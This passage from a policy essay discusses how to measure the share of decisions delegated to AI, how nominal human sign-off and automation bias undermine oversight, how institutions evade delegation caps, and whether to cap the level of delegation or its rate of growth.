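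A similar test works for recommendations. An office could take a random set of files in which the system recommends refusal, show the recommendation to half of the officers and hide it from the rest. If the first group refuses 90 per cent and the second 60 per cent, the recommendation has changed the outcome in about 30 cases out of 100. The rate at which officers agree with the system does not measure this effect, because an officer who agrees might have reached the same conclusion alone. The test takes staff time and has to be repeated after each major update, so offices will probably estimate influence occasionally rather than track it daily.

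Employers often use such filters without deciding how much authority to give them. In Chief Talent Officer's account, a tool begins by summarising applications and later ranks them. Someone then sets a cutoff because there are too many applications to read, and eventually the cutoff triggers rejection emails. In a 2022 survey by SHRM, an American association of personnel professionals, 64 per cent of respondents said their automation or AI tools automatically filter out unqualified applicants. Nineteen per cent of the organisations using such tools said the tools had overlooked or excluded qualified people.

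The question of who decided has also reached the courts. According to Chief Talent Officer, applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* accused Workday, which sells screening software, of discrimination. A US federal judge let the case go ahead because employers may have delegated to Workday's AI the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The judge's reasoning depended heavily on how far the tool could decide for itself. The court has not yet ruled on liability, but in 2025 it preliminarily certified a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over. If courts look at what a tool does rather than who makes the final offer, they will need much the same evidence as enforcing a cap would require.

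### Scales of authority

Several scales try to grade AI's role in a decision, from helping with it to making it. Chief Talent Officer's scale has four steps. At "assist", AI helps a person do the work, for example by summarising interview notes. At "inform", it supplies analysis for the person to weigh. At "recommend", it proposes an action or a ranking. At "determine", its output takes effect unless someone steps in. The publication describes the scale as a management framework, not a validated instrument, and applies it to each decision separately, so the same manager might give AI wide latitude in drafting a policy document and hardly any in a dismissal.

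The last step, "determine", is a workable definition of when AI settles a decision. It applies when the AI's output takes effect unless someone intervenes, which an inspector can check in the software's settings. It also covers the hiring filter, whose rejections stand unless someone looks for them. Its weakness is that a recommendation an officer signs without examining it is still classed as "recommend", the step below, even though the AI has in practice determined the outcome.

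More steps don't necessarily make a scale more precise. Ross Dawson's *Framework*, which the consultant developed with clients, has twelve levels, from human-only decisions to full delegation. At the sixth level, AI proposes an action and people approve it or take it into account. At the eighth, AI operates autonomously but needs human approval before anything happens; the *Framework*'s example is a recommendation to change suppliers. A refusal that AI proposes and an officer approves could belong at either level. This ambiguity is harmless when people are discussing how to organise work, but if a cap's threshold fell between those two levels, two honest inspectors could report very different shares for the same office.

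Epoch AI rates each research task from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI assists while a person does most of the work and reviews everything. At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, AI leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, redirects it when needed and approves the output. At level 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and invites others to find better methods.

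Any such scale ranks levels of delegation but does not measure the distance between them. Going from 4 to 5 may change who controls the result far more than going from 1 to 2, so an average of the ratings would mean little. A regulator would do better to publish the whole distribution and apply the cap to the share of decisions rated above a stated level.

### Existing measurements

The largest public record of automated decisions covers the moderation of online content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send their moderation decisions, with reasons, to a database managed by the European Commission. Every published entry states whether the decision was automated (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). *Automated Transparency* (2024) contrasts this live record of individual decisions with earlier transparency reports, which gave totals over six months or more.

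*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of what social media companies submitted to that database, found a gap in the definitions that makes the delegated share harder to calculate. A decision counts as fully automated if the "entire decision-process was carried out without human intervention", but the documentation doesn't define whether that process begins when a user reports a post or when the software examines it. Meta's platforms declared heavy use of fully automated decisions in their own transparency reports but submitted none to the database, where they labelled most decisions partially automated. A cap on fully automated decisions would not have affected Meta if it had been applied to the database figures.

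The database also records whether automated means found the content, but only as yes or no. The audit suggests using the same three answers as for the decision: fully, partially or not automated. This would help with the problem of the 100 large claims, where the machine selects what people see. Two other limits are harder to fix. The entries cover only decisions to restrict content or accounts, so the denominator omits posts that software examined and left alone. And because the database must exclude personal data, as *Record Sufficiency* points out, outsiders who doubt a label may not be able to examine the case behind it.

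The law defines delegation more precisely in financial markets. The EU's 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments treats trading as algorithmic when a computer determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. Traders must flag these orders so that exchanges can identify them. The measured share still depends on what is counted and how the trading is identified. The European Securities and Markets Authority examined high-frequency trading, a very fast form of algorithmic trading, in a sample of 100 stocks during one month of 2013. Firms that specialised in it accounted for 24 per cent of the value traded, 30 per cent of trades and 58 per cent of orders. Their share of orders was higher because they send many orders that never lead to a trade. When the authority instead identified high-frequency trading by how quickly traders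 changed or cancelled their orders, the figures were 43, 49 and 76 per cent. None of these figures reflects the fact that people choose the strategies.

Public registers of algorithms, such as the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, are less useful for measuring this share because they are organised by system. They help an inspector find out which systems exist, as a bank's register of outsourced services does for those services, but an agency with one registered tool may use it for ten decisions a year or for all of them.

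In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index that uses Epoch AI's scale to measure how much of its AI work Claude performs. This is the closest thing to a delegated share for a whole field of skilled work. According to Mint, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none of the work measured was at level 5.

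The delegated share in August was therefore zero, 26 per cent or more than 90 per cent, depending on what counts as delegated. If a decision counts only when AI's output takes effect without a person's approval, zero is the closest of the three, since people still approve the output at level 4. The 26 per cent figure is easily reported without this qualification. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary writes that Claude drives more than a quarter of the work, which leaves out the person supervising it.

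The speed of the increase is also hard to interpret, because the share at level 4 doesn't show how far the work moved to get there. If much of it was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have raised all of it to level 4 by August. If it moved up from level 2, the change in how people work was much larger. This matters for limiting the growth of delegation, because a rule tied to one threshold could register a sudden jump when work had changed gradually.

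Anthropic compiled the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. Work that people settle in conversation leaves little trace in such records, so the index may overstate Claude's part. The models' ratings of how much of a task they led could also be too high or too low. In a separate study of about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Anthropic checked a model's labels against automatic logs and found over 90 per cent agreement for coding sessions. This gives some reassurance about using models as raters, but logs only record what a program did, so they can't confirm who led a research project, which takes judgement about where the ideas came from.

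### What a usable measure would need

Asking staff how much AI decides is cheap but unreliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a staff survey on model use that Anthropic had cited in a risk report. It concluded that the results were weak evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

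A regulator would want logs instead. For each case, the log should record what the system produced, whether a person opened the file before or after seeing that output, who had the power to change the result, and what would have happened if nobody had acted. The logs must include cases that no person saw. They should also record changes to the settings, since in Chief Talent Officer's example a new cutoff shifted more authority to the machine than any single decision did. Employers can ask for some of this information when they buy a tool. Chief Talent Officer suggests asking vendors whether reviewers can search the pool of rejected applicants and whether the system logs every change to its authority.

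The list of decisions has to stay fixed long enough to compare one year with the next. Epoch AI splits a task in two when AI would plausibly automate its parts at different times. This rule works well for research, but an institution under a cap should not apply it to itself, because every split changes the share. The regulator should control the list and recalculate past years' shares whenever the list is revised. Otherwise, an office could appear to halve its delegation when only the list had changed.

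Outside audits matter more under a cap than for a voluntary index. An AI company may be happy to report that its product does a lot, but an institution near its cap has a strong incentive to report that AI does little. Meta's two sets of figures show how much such descriptions can differ even without a cap. Auditors therefore need access to the underlying cases so that they can grade a random sample themselves.

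There are signs that AI companies will allow this kind of access. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR has already spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate does not measure the share of work Claude leads. Anthropic's redactions also limited how precisely METR could report its estimates. A regulator should avoid this problem by giving the auditor of a legal cap the right to publish the share it measures.

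Finally, the measure needs a stated margin for two kinds of error. The first comes from sampling. If auditors grade 1,000 randomly chosen claims and find that AI settled 70 per cent of them, the true share is probably within about three percentage points of that. A larger sample narrows the range.

The second comes from misclassification, and a larger sample doesn't help with it. Let f be the chance that the measurement counts a human decision as the machine's, and m the chance that it counts a machine decision as a person's. The true share is then

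true share = (measured share − f) / (1 − f − m)

If both kinds of mistake occur 10 per cent of the time, an office with a measured share of 70 per cent has really delegated 75 per cent, and an office that has delegated nothing would appear to have delegated 10 per cent. A single figure such as "90 per cent agreement" therefore isn't enough to correct the measured share, because the correction depends on the rate of each kind of mistake. Anthropic's February figure of less than 1 per cent suggests that its raters hardly ever rated work as level 4 by mistake that month, because frequent mistakes of that kind would have produced a higher figure. It doesn't show how much level 4 work they missed.

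A regulator would also have to decide whether the margin of error counts against an office. If an office complies whenever its measured share is at or below 70 per cent, poor measurement can hide a breach. If the measured share plus its margin of error must stay below 70 per cent, an office with a margin of three points has to keep its measured share under 67 per cent, and one with a margin of ten points has to keep it under 60. The stricter rule gives institutions a reason to keep better logs, because each point they cut from the margin raises their permitted measured share by a point.

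## Nominal human sign-off and the enforcement of caps

An institution under a cap can appear to comply by having a person approve every decision its AI system makes without really examining it. If a regulator counts this nominal sign-off as a human decision, the cap does not limit how much the institution delegates to AI.

Suppose an agency settles 10,000 cases a day and employs 20 reviewers, each with six hours a day for reviewing. Together they have 120 hours, or 43 seconds per case. If a real review takes six minutes, they can review at most 1,200 cases. They sign the other 8,800 without a real review, so the AI system settles 88 per cent of the caseload even though a person has signed all of it.

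The true figure is probably higher, because signing also takes time. If opening and approving an unread case takes ten seconds, the reviewers can properly examine only about 950 cases, and the delegated share rises to about 91 per cent. If they divide their time evenly among all the cases, none gets a real review and the share is 100 per cent. The agency would need 167 people to review every case, or 50 to comply with a 70 per cent cap if it openly automated the rest.

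The general formula is

delegated share = 1 − (reviewers × minutes each) / (cases × minutes per real review)

An inspector can get the number of reviewers, their hours and the number of cases from payroll and case records. The agency will dispute how long a real review takes, so the inspector should time experienced staff as they review a sample of files without seeing the system's recommendation.

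### Five conditions for a real decision

The parts of oversight capacity, applied to a single case, give five conditions for a human sign-off to be a real decision. The reviewer must be competent to decide without the AI system, have enough time, have information that doesn't come from the system, have the power to refuse its recommendation, and face no penalty for refusing. If any of these conditions is missing, the system has in practice decided the case.

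The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, endorses a similar list. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning the overseer tries to prevent harm. The absence of a penalty is a more practical condition to write into a rule than fitting intentions, because an inspector can find out what the employer rewards and punishes but can't observe intentions.

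The inspector can test reviewers' competence by giving them old files with the recommendation removed and comparing their answers with an expert panel's. She can test how informed they are by checking whether they open the underlying file, and whether they do so before or after seeing the system's recommendation. She can test their power to refuse by checking whether a refusal takes effect by itself or needs a manager's approval. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

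Penalties for overruling the system are harder to find, because few employers write them down. The inspector could compare the appraisals and workloads of reviewers who often overrule the system with those of colleagues who rarely do. She should also look at the screen they work on. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation, each refusal takes several minutes that the reviewer does not have. Asking for a brief reason for both approvals and refusals would remove the difference.

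The EDPS recommends a presumption of automation where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. Under a cap, the same presumption would make a signature count as nominal until the institution showed otherwise.

### Reviewers who did not review

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to EDPS, investigations found that many staff passed them without a proper review, in an organisation whose targets rewarded the number of notices issued. Robodebt matched data by fixed rules rather than AI, but its staff, like the agency's 20 reviewers, knew how to check a notice and had the authority to stop it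 while working for an employer that wanted volume.

Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could override the result throughout this period, but four of the five conditions were not met. Advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

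Spain's VioGén system, which estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, shows how hard it is to detect rubber-stamping from statistics. An external audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That rate would be appropriate if the system were wrong in 5 per cent of cases and officers caught every error, but it would also result if the system were wrong in 20 per cent of cases and officers caught only a quarter of the errors. Determining which is true requires re-examining the cases.

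### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could seemingly avoid it by having a clerk nominally sign off on each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

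In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank generally could not give one. It also read article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

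Some accounts overstate the judgment. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes it as a finding that bank employees' checks were not meaningful. The court treated the score itself as the decision, relying on the German court's finding about how often a low score leads to a refusal, and did not examine how bank employees worked. A regulator can use that approach without proving how individual employees reasoned. But the court did not quantify "strongly" or give guidance on a bank whose staff depart from the score in, say, one case out of five.

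Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cap delegation, since a company that meets one of its exceptions may automate every decision. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must offer human intervention on request, but the person who intervenes may have 43 seconds to review the decision.

The European Commission proposed changing the article in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026. The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, which had yet to adopt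 a position according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, so the old wording still applies.

The EU's AI Act addresses the reviewer's situation more directly. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems. On Barot's reading, the act requires that overseers be able to detect errors, depart from the output or interrupt the system, and that they know about the tendency to trust the output too much. Article 26 covers the organisations that use such systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. This wording covers two of the five conditions. "Support" might include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time or protection from penalties.

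In practice, companies point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves oversight, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart shows who is responsible, but the agency's would look just as good with 20 reviewers as with 167. These duties also do not apply yet. Stand-alone high-risk systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, but now have until 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The deadline for systems built into regulated products has moved back a year, to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm COBALT.

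American proposals describe what the review must involve. California's SB 947 would require an independent review before a dismissal. A manager who read only the system's summary would not meet that requirement, and a manager who dismissed 80 people an hour almost certainly wouldn't either. The word "predominantly" in the federal No Robot Bosses Act raises the same difficulty as "strongly" in the SCHUFA case.

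### Automation bias

Giving reviewers time and authority may not be enough, because seeing a recommendation changes what people think. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. In a 2021 experiment on antidepressant prescribing, Jacobs and colleagues showed 220 clinicians descriptions of patients, some with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. Barot reports that clinicians with the recommendations did about as well overall as those without, and both groups did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, clinicians who saw its advice did worse than those who didn't. According to EDPS, this happened when the advice came with limited but easily understood explanations, so an explanation may make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms were significantly less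 accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience.

The cause may not be trust in machines. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors diagnostic advice that always came from humans but labelled some of it as coming from AI. The more expert doctors rated the "AI" advice lower, yet their diagnoses got better or worse with the quality of the advice, whatever its label. Barot suggests that the doctors may not have formed their own view before seeing the advice. If so, a second human reviewer will be as easily led by the first reviewer's conclusion as by a machine's.

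People also sometimes trust algorithms too little. In forecasting tasks by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen an algorithm make errors chose human predictions instead, even when these were wrong up to twice as often. An office whose reviewers distrust the system could therefore have a high override rate and worse decisions.

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, argues from such evidence that people mostly can't provide the oversight that rules require of them, and that these rules also legitimise flawed systems. An official who would hesitate to let a dubious algorithm decide alone can feel comfortable adopting it if somebody will check its output. In an experiment that Barot describes, Green and a colleague showed participants an algorithm's score and asked them to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. The participants did worse than the algorithm,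 could not judge its performance or their own, and added their own bias against certain groups to the algorithm's.

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, fits Green's argument. EDPS reports that Watson's providers relied on oncologists to catch mistakes, while many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge unsafe recommendations. It also warns that organisations may put less effort into testing a system when they expect people to catch its faults. A cap could have this effect on a larger scale. If an agency delegates 70 per cent of its cases and signs the rest without reading them, the cap gives the public a reason to believe that people still decide 30 per cent.

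### Who takes the blame

When an accident happens, the person nearest the controls tends to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the company and its technology from responsibility the way a car's crumple zone protects passengers from the force of a crash.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. According to EDPS, US accident investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber's system had done too little to keep her attentive. She had a duty to watch and was at fault, but a company that pays someone to watch a car that nearly always drives correctly should expect that person's attention to drift.

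A reviewer with 43 seconds per case is in a weaker position, because she cannot do the job however hard she concentrates. When one of the 8,800 unread refusals seriously harms someone, her name is on it, and the agency can say that a qualified officer approved the decision. Nominal sign-off therefore hides delegation from a regulator and also shifts the blame from the people who decided how many reviewers to hire to a reviewer who had no say in that decision.

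### Can oversight be made to work?

The reply to Green is that most of these failures come from choices about how the review is organised. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the system's, as some radiology departments already ask doctors to do. Two people can assess the same case without knowing each other's answer, which EDPS prefers to a second reading where bias is the concern. Training that exposes operators to the system's failures has reduced automation bias in experiments.

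Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation saves little or no time, and independent double review takes twice the staff. These measures also can't give reviewers a reason to overrule the AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An insurer's reviewers may also put the company first and miss wrongful refusals, even if their screens are well designed.

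Green's objection is much weaker if reviewers' signatures count only once their institution has shown that the reviewers catch errors. Laux, whose proposals EDPS summarises, would require organisations to justify using an automated system and to publish the results of tests on how well people oversee it. Organisations could then no longer use a human signature to justify deploying an untested system. No one has yet shown how many institutions could pass such a test at a cost they would accept.

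### Enforcement tools and how institutions evade them

A caseload limit is a better remedy for 43-second reviews than a minimum review time, because it is harder to evade. Software can refuse a signature until a file has been open for six minutes, but it can't make anybody read the file, and reviewers will learn to open several at once. If each case takes six minutes, nobody can review more than 60 in six hours, so a reviewer who signs 500 in a day has broken the limit however long the files were open. An employer can still hire low-paid staff to sign off cases they don't understand, or press for a limit based on the easiest cases. Social media moderation shows the result of such practices. Companies often outsource the review of posts that software has flagged, and their subcontractors' staff must assess some of the worst material within seconds, often without psychological support.

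Override rates are easy to collect and useful for comparing reviewers. If 19 officers each overrule the system in 3 to 6 per cent of similar cases and the twentieth never does, the agency should check her files. Setting a target for the rate does harm. Suppose the system is wrong in 2 per cent of the 1,200 cases that the agency actually reviews, which makes 24 errors, and a regulator demands a 10 per cent override rate. The reviewers must then overrule the system in 120 cases, and it was right in at least 96 of them.

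A regulator could test reviewers' attention directly by slipping files with known mistakes into their queue. Airport security uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they found them. If reviewers catch 65 out of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 55 and 75 per cent. The regulator must also count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects every file will catch every planted error. It should write the test files itself, because an office that writes its own test is likely to make it too easy. The test covers only mistakes that somebody thought of, and the office must make sure that no planted refusal reaches a real claimant.

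The catch rate shows how much the reviewers add. Let a be the share of cases that the AI gets right by itself, k the share that people review, picked at random, and c the share of errors they catch in those cases. The share of correct decisions at the end is then

quality = a + (1 − a) × c × k

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, a theoretical paper, rearranges this to find how many cases people must review to reach a target:

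k ≥ (target − a) / ((1 − a) × c)

In his example, the AI is right 55 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 65 per cent of its errors. To reach the target of 80 per cent, they must review at least 85 per cent of cases. The agency's 20 reviewers can examine only 12 per cent, which would raise quality from 55 to 58.5 per cent. The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct decision, so it overstates the benefit of review. Even reviewing every case may not meet a higher target. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 65 per cent of its errors, checking every case raises quality to 98.25 per cent, so no caseload limit can raise it to 99 per cent.

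Azevedo also describes "masking", in which good reviewers make the system look better than it is. If the AI is right in two cases out of three and reviewers who check everything catch 70 per cent of its errors, 90 per cent of the final decisions are correct. A manager who sees only that figure may conclude that the system hardly needs reviewers, and cut the people whose corrections raised it. The agency should therefore judge the system on its uncorrected recommendations.

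Audits can combine all of these checks, and they work better unannounced because any office can review carefully for a week if it knows an audit is coming. Logs help the auditor check ordinary days, but the AI Act requires organisations to keep them for at least six months, which is too short for an auditor who comes once a year. Audits also find errors only after the decisions have taken effect. The EDPS makes this point about any review by sampling, and adds that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of a mistake. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

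Personal liability can make reviewers defer to the system instead of checking its decisions carefully. Barot notes that if people attribute a decision to the algorithm, departing from it feels risky to the person in charge. A reviewer can share the blame for a mistake if she followed the system, but not if she overruled it. Liability also worsens the crumple zone if it falls on a reviewer who cannot control her caseload. It would make more sense to hold the executive who sets the caseload liable, since he can calculate in advance whether there are enough reviewers. He will say that he relied on his managers' assurances, so the rule should require him to sign the staffing calculation himself.

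A licence lets the regulator stop an institution from using its system until reviewers pass the tests. The threat of withdrawing the licence works early on, but not against an office that is down to its last eight officers, because withdrawal would leave thousands of people unpaid. Article 26's requirement that organisations suspend a system that presents a risk has the same weakness. The regulator therefore has to check the licence's conditions while the office can still work without the system.

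Fines leave the service running, but they have to exceed what the institution saves by cheating. An agency that needs 50 reviewers to comply with a 70 per cent cap but employs 20 saves 30 salaries, or €1.5 million a year at €50,000 each. If the regulator detects one breach in ten, a fine must reach €15 million to make cheating unprofitable. A public agency would pay the fine out of money meant for claimants, so fines suit companies better.

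### Leakage to vendors and rivals

A cap on one institution can push decisions into another. A bank that may automate only 70 per cent of its loan decisions could buy scores from a vendor, have its staff apply them and report that people decided every case. The vendor could argue, as SCHUFA did, that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. Neither company would then report an automated loan decision. The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument, and a cap would need to rule it out too. The bank should have to count a decision as delegated if a supplier's system settled it, and obtain the records to prove it from the supplier.

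Firms can also avoid a cap by moving work abroad. An insurer could send its claims to an affiliate in a country without a cap, where software settles them overnight. Basing the cap on the claimant's location instead of the office's would remove this advantage, but auditors would have trouble making surprise inspections of reviewers abroad.

Competition from uncapped firms can weaken a cap even if every capped firm obeys it. Suppose capped insurers, which delegate 70 per cent of claims to AI, handle half the market, and uncapped rivals, which delegate everything, handle the other half. AI then settles 85 per cent of claims across the market. If the capped insurers lose half of their customers to the rivals, the figure rises to 92.5 per cent, and fewer people in the industry know how to decide a claim.

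Customers leave faster when review costs more relative to the price of the product. At €40 an hour, a six-minute review costs €4, so reviewing 30 per cent of claims adds €1.20 to the average claim. That is about 0.1 per cent of a €1,000 claim, which few policyholders would notice. For a company that moderates posts for a few cents each, the same review would cost many times the price of the work. A cap on such a company alone would drive it out of business, so a regulator would have to cap every firm that serves the same customers or leave that kind of work uncapped.

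## Caps on the level of delegation and limits on its rate of growth

A regulator that can count delegated decisions and tell real human decisions from nominal ones still has to choose whether to cap the share of decisions delegated to AI or limit how much that share grows each year.

Suppose the benefits office has delegated 10 per cent of its claims, which leaves work for 90 of its 100 officers. Under a rate limit of five percentage points a year, it could reach 40 per cent after six years and 100 per cent after eighteen. A level cap of 40 per cent would prevent full delegation, but the office could reach the cap in the first month and drop a third of its remaining officers. Both rules are needed to prevent both full delegation and sudden staff cuts.

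The unit of a rate limit matters too. The table shows the highest delegated share that five different rules would allow.

| Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 6 | Year 12 | Year 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 40% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Five percentage points a year | 10% | 15% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Both of these | 10% | 15% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Growth of a fifth a year | 10% | 12% | 30% | 89% | 100% |
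| A tenth of the remaining human work a year | 10% | 19% | 52% | 75% | 86% |

Growth of a fifth a year would let an office that has already delegated 80 per cent of its work add 16 points in a single year. Even under the five-point rule, the steps become harsher for the staff, because the first takes over the work of five officers out of 90 and the seventeenth takes over the work of five out of the last ten. Limiting each step to a tenth of the work people still do avoids this. The office could move nine points in the first year but only one and a half in the eighteenth.

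### What each limit protects

If lasting skill depends on the level of delegation, as it does in the steady-state formula derived from Park and colleagues' equation, a limit on how fast delegation grows only delays the loss of skill. A cap on the level can prevent that loss, provided that people actually decide the remaining claims themselves.

A rate limit gives an office time to find errors before it delegates much more of its work, and gives courts, auditors and legislators time to adapt. Suppose appeals take two years to reveal that the system wrongly refuses a class of claims. An office limited to five percentage points a year will have handed over at most ten more points of its caseload by then, or 6,000 claims a year, while an office with no limit might have handed over everything. The limit also makes staffing easier to manage. If officers serve for 30 years, about three of the 90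 retire each year, so a five-point step leaves only two to retrain or move to other work.

But the office gains little from the delay if it trains nobody during those eighteen years. Similarly, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models rules for slowing down AI companies and argues that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection. In Gan's scenario, a company can keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and finish no more than a year late only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured that productivity.

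Gan also distinguishes the danger that builds up with every month a system runs from the danger of each step to a stronger system. Slowing down adds months without reducing the number of steps. Each new kind of claim the benefits office hands over brings a risk of setting the system up wrongly. A slower schedule reduces that risk only if the staff check one step before taking the next.

### The model behind "Technology Speed Limits"

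Koh and Sanguanmoo give a formal argument for limiting speed. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and a regulator decides what to charge for or forbid. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. The further it spreads, the more society gains if it is beneficial or loses if it is harmful.

The firm can learn more by doing, which means scaling up and seeing what happens, or by waiting, which means staying at the same scale as time passes. The benefits office learns by doing when it gives the system a new kind of claim, and by waiting when appeals come in on claims the system has already decided. Scaling up is risky because the firm in the model can never scale back down, while waiting delays the benefits. The two ways of learning also interact, since a side effect may appear only after enough time at a large scale. Earlier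 models, by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Joshua Gans, each covered only one of them.

The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may gain more than society does from success or lose less from failure. Suppose society gains 10 if the technology is beneficial and loses 10 if it is harmful, while the firm gains 10 or loses only 2. If the technology has a 30 per cent chance of being beneficial, the firm will go ahead because it expects to gain 1.6, even though society expects to lose 4. The firm breaks even at a chance of about 17 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for society.

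The regulator can't simply ask the firm what it knows, because the firm has reasons to answer misleadingly. It can, however, work out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The level on that path becomes the firm's cap in each period:

charge in period t = 0 if level in t ≤ cap in t, and infinite otherwise

An infinite charge amounts to a ban. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit because the regulator revises the cap as it learns.

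Under their Theorem 1, no other scheme of charges, subsidies or bans guarantees the regulator a better minimum than the speed limit does, whatever the firm might know and however far its interests diverge from society's within the model. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator can't do better than choosing the path itself, so no scheme can guarantee more than that. The speed limit guarantees at least as much, because a better-informed firm can depart from the regulator's path only by staying below the cap. Since the firm is less cautious than society, any reason that persuades it to hold back is also good enough for society.

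The "worst case" here covers what the firm knows and wants. Harm from the technology is still averaged over the regulator's beliefs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a disaster won't happen. It also doesn't guarantee that the speed limit gives the best result in typical cases. A firm that learns early that its technology is safe would still have to wait until the regulator learned enough to raise the cap.

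Theorem 2 shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee against both kinds of uncertainty. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another rule would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Other rules with the same guarantee must impose the same limit, but some also reward the firm for moving closer to it. A regulator would later want to withdraw such a reward, because it discourages the firm from stopping when it gets bad news. The result is useful for legislation because a parliament usually can't stop its successors from changing the law.

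Koh and Sanguanmoo add that time also allows people to reduce the harm, for instance through safety research or new legal rules. In an extension of their model, a harmful technology can become beneficial, at a rate that is lower when the technology is already widespread. The adaptive speed limit remains the best rule, but its path takes this possibility into account.

This speed limit is formally a level cap that the regulator revises over time. Suppose the cap for the benefits office is 15 per cent in the first year and rises by five points each year. If the office stayed at 10 per cent for five years, it could jump to 40 in the sixth, whereas a limit on growth of five points a year would stop it at 15. Such a jump does no extra damage in the model, but in a real office it would leave little time for retraining. The theorems also don't imply that the cap should rise slowly, and a regulator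 confident that the technology was beneficial could set a high cap at once.

### How well the model fits an institution

The assumption of irreversibility only partly fits the benefits office. At 40 per cent delegation, the office still has 60 officers who can take some claims back, so it can learn by doing. With eight officers left, it can take back almost none. This is a reason for limits that tighten as delegation rises, as they do under the rule based on a tenth of the remaining human work.

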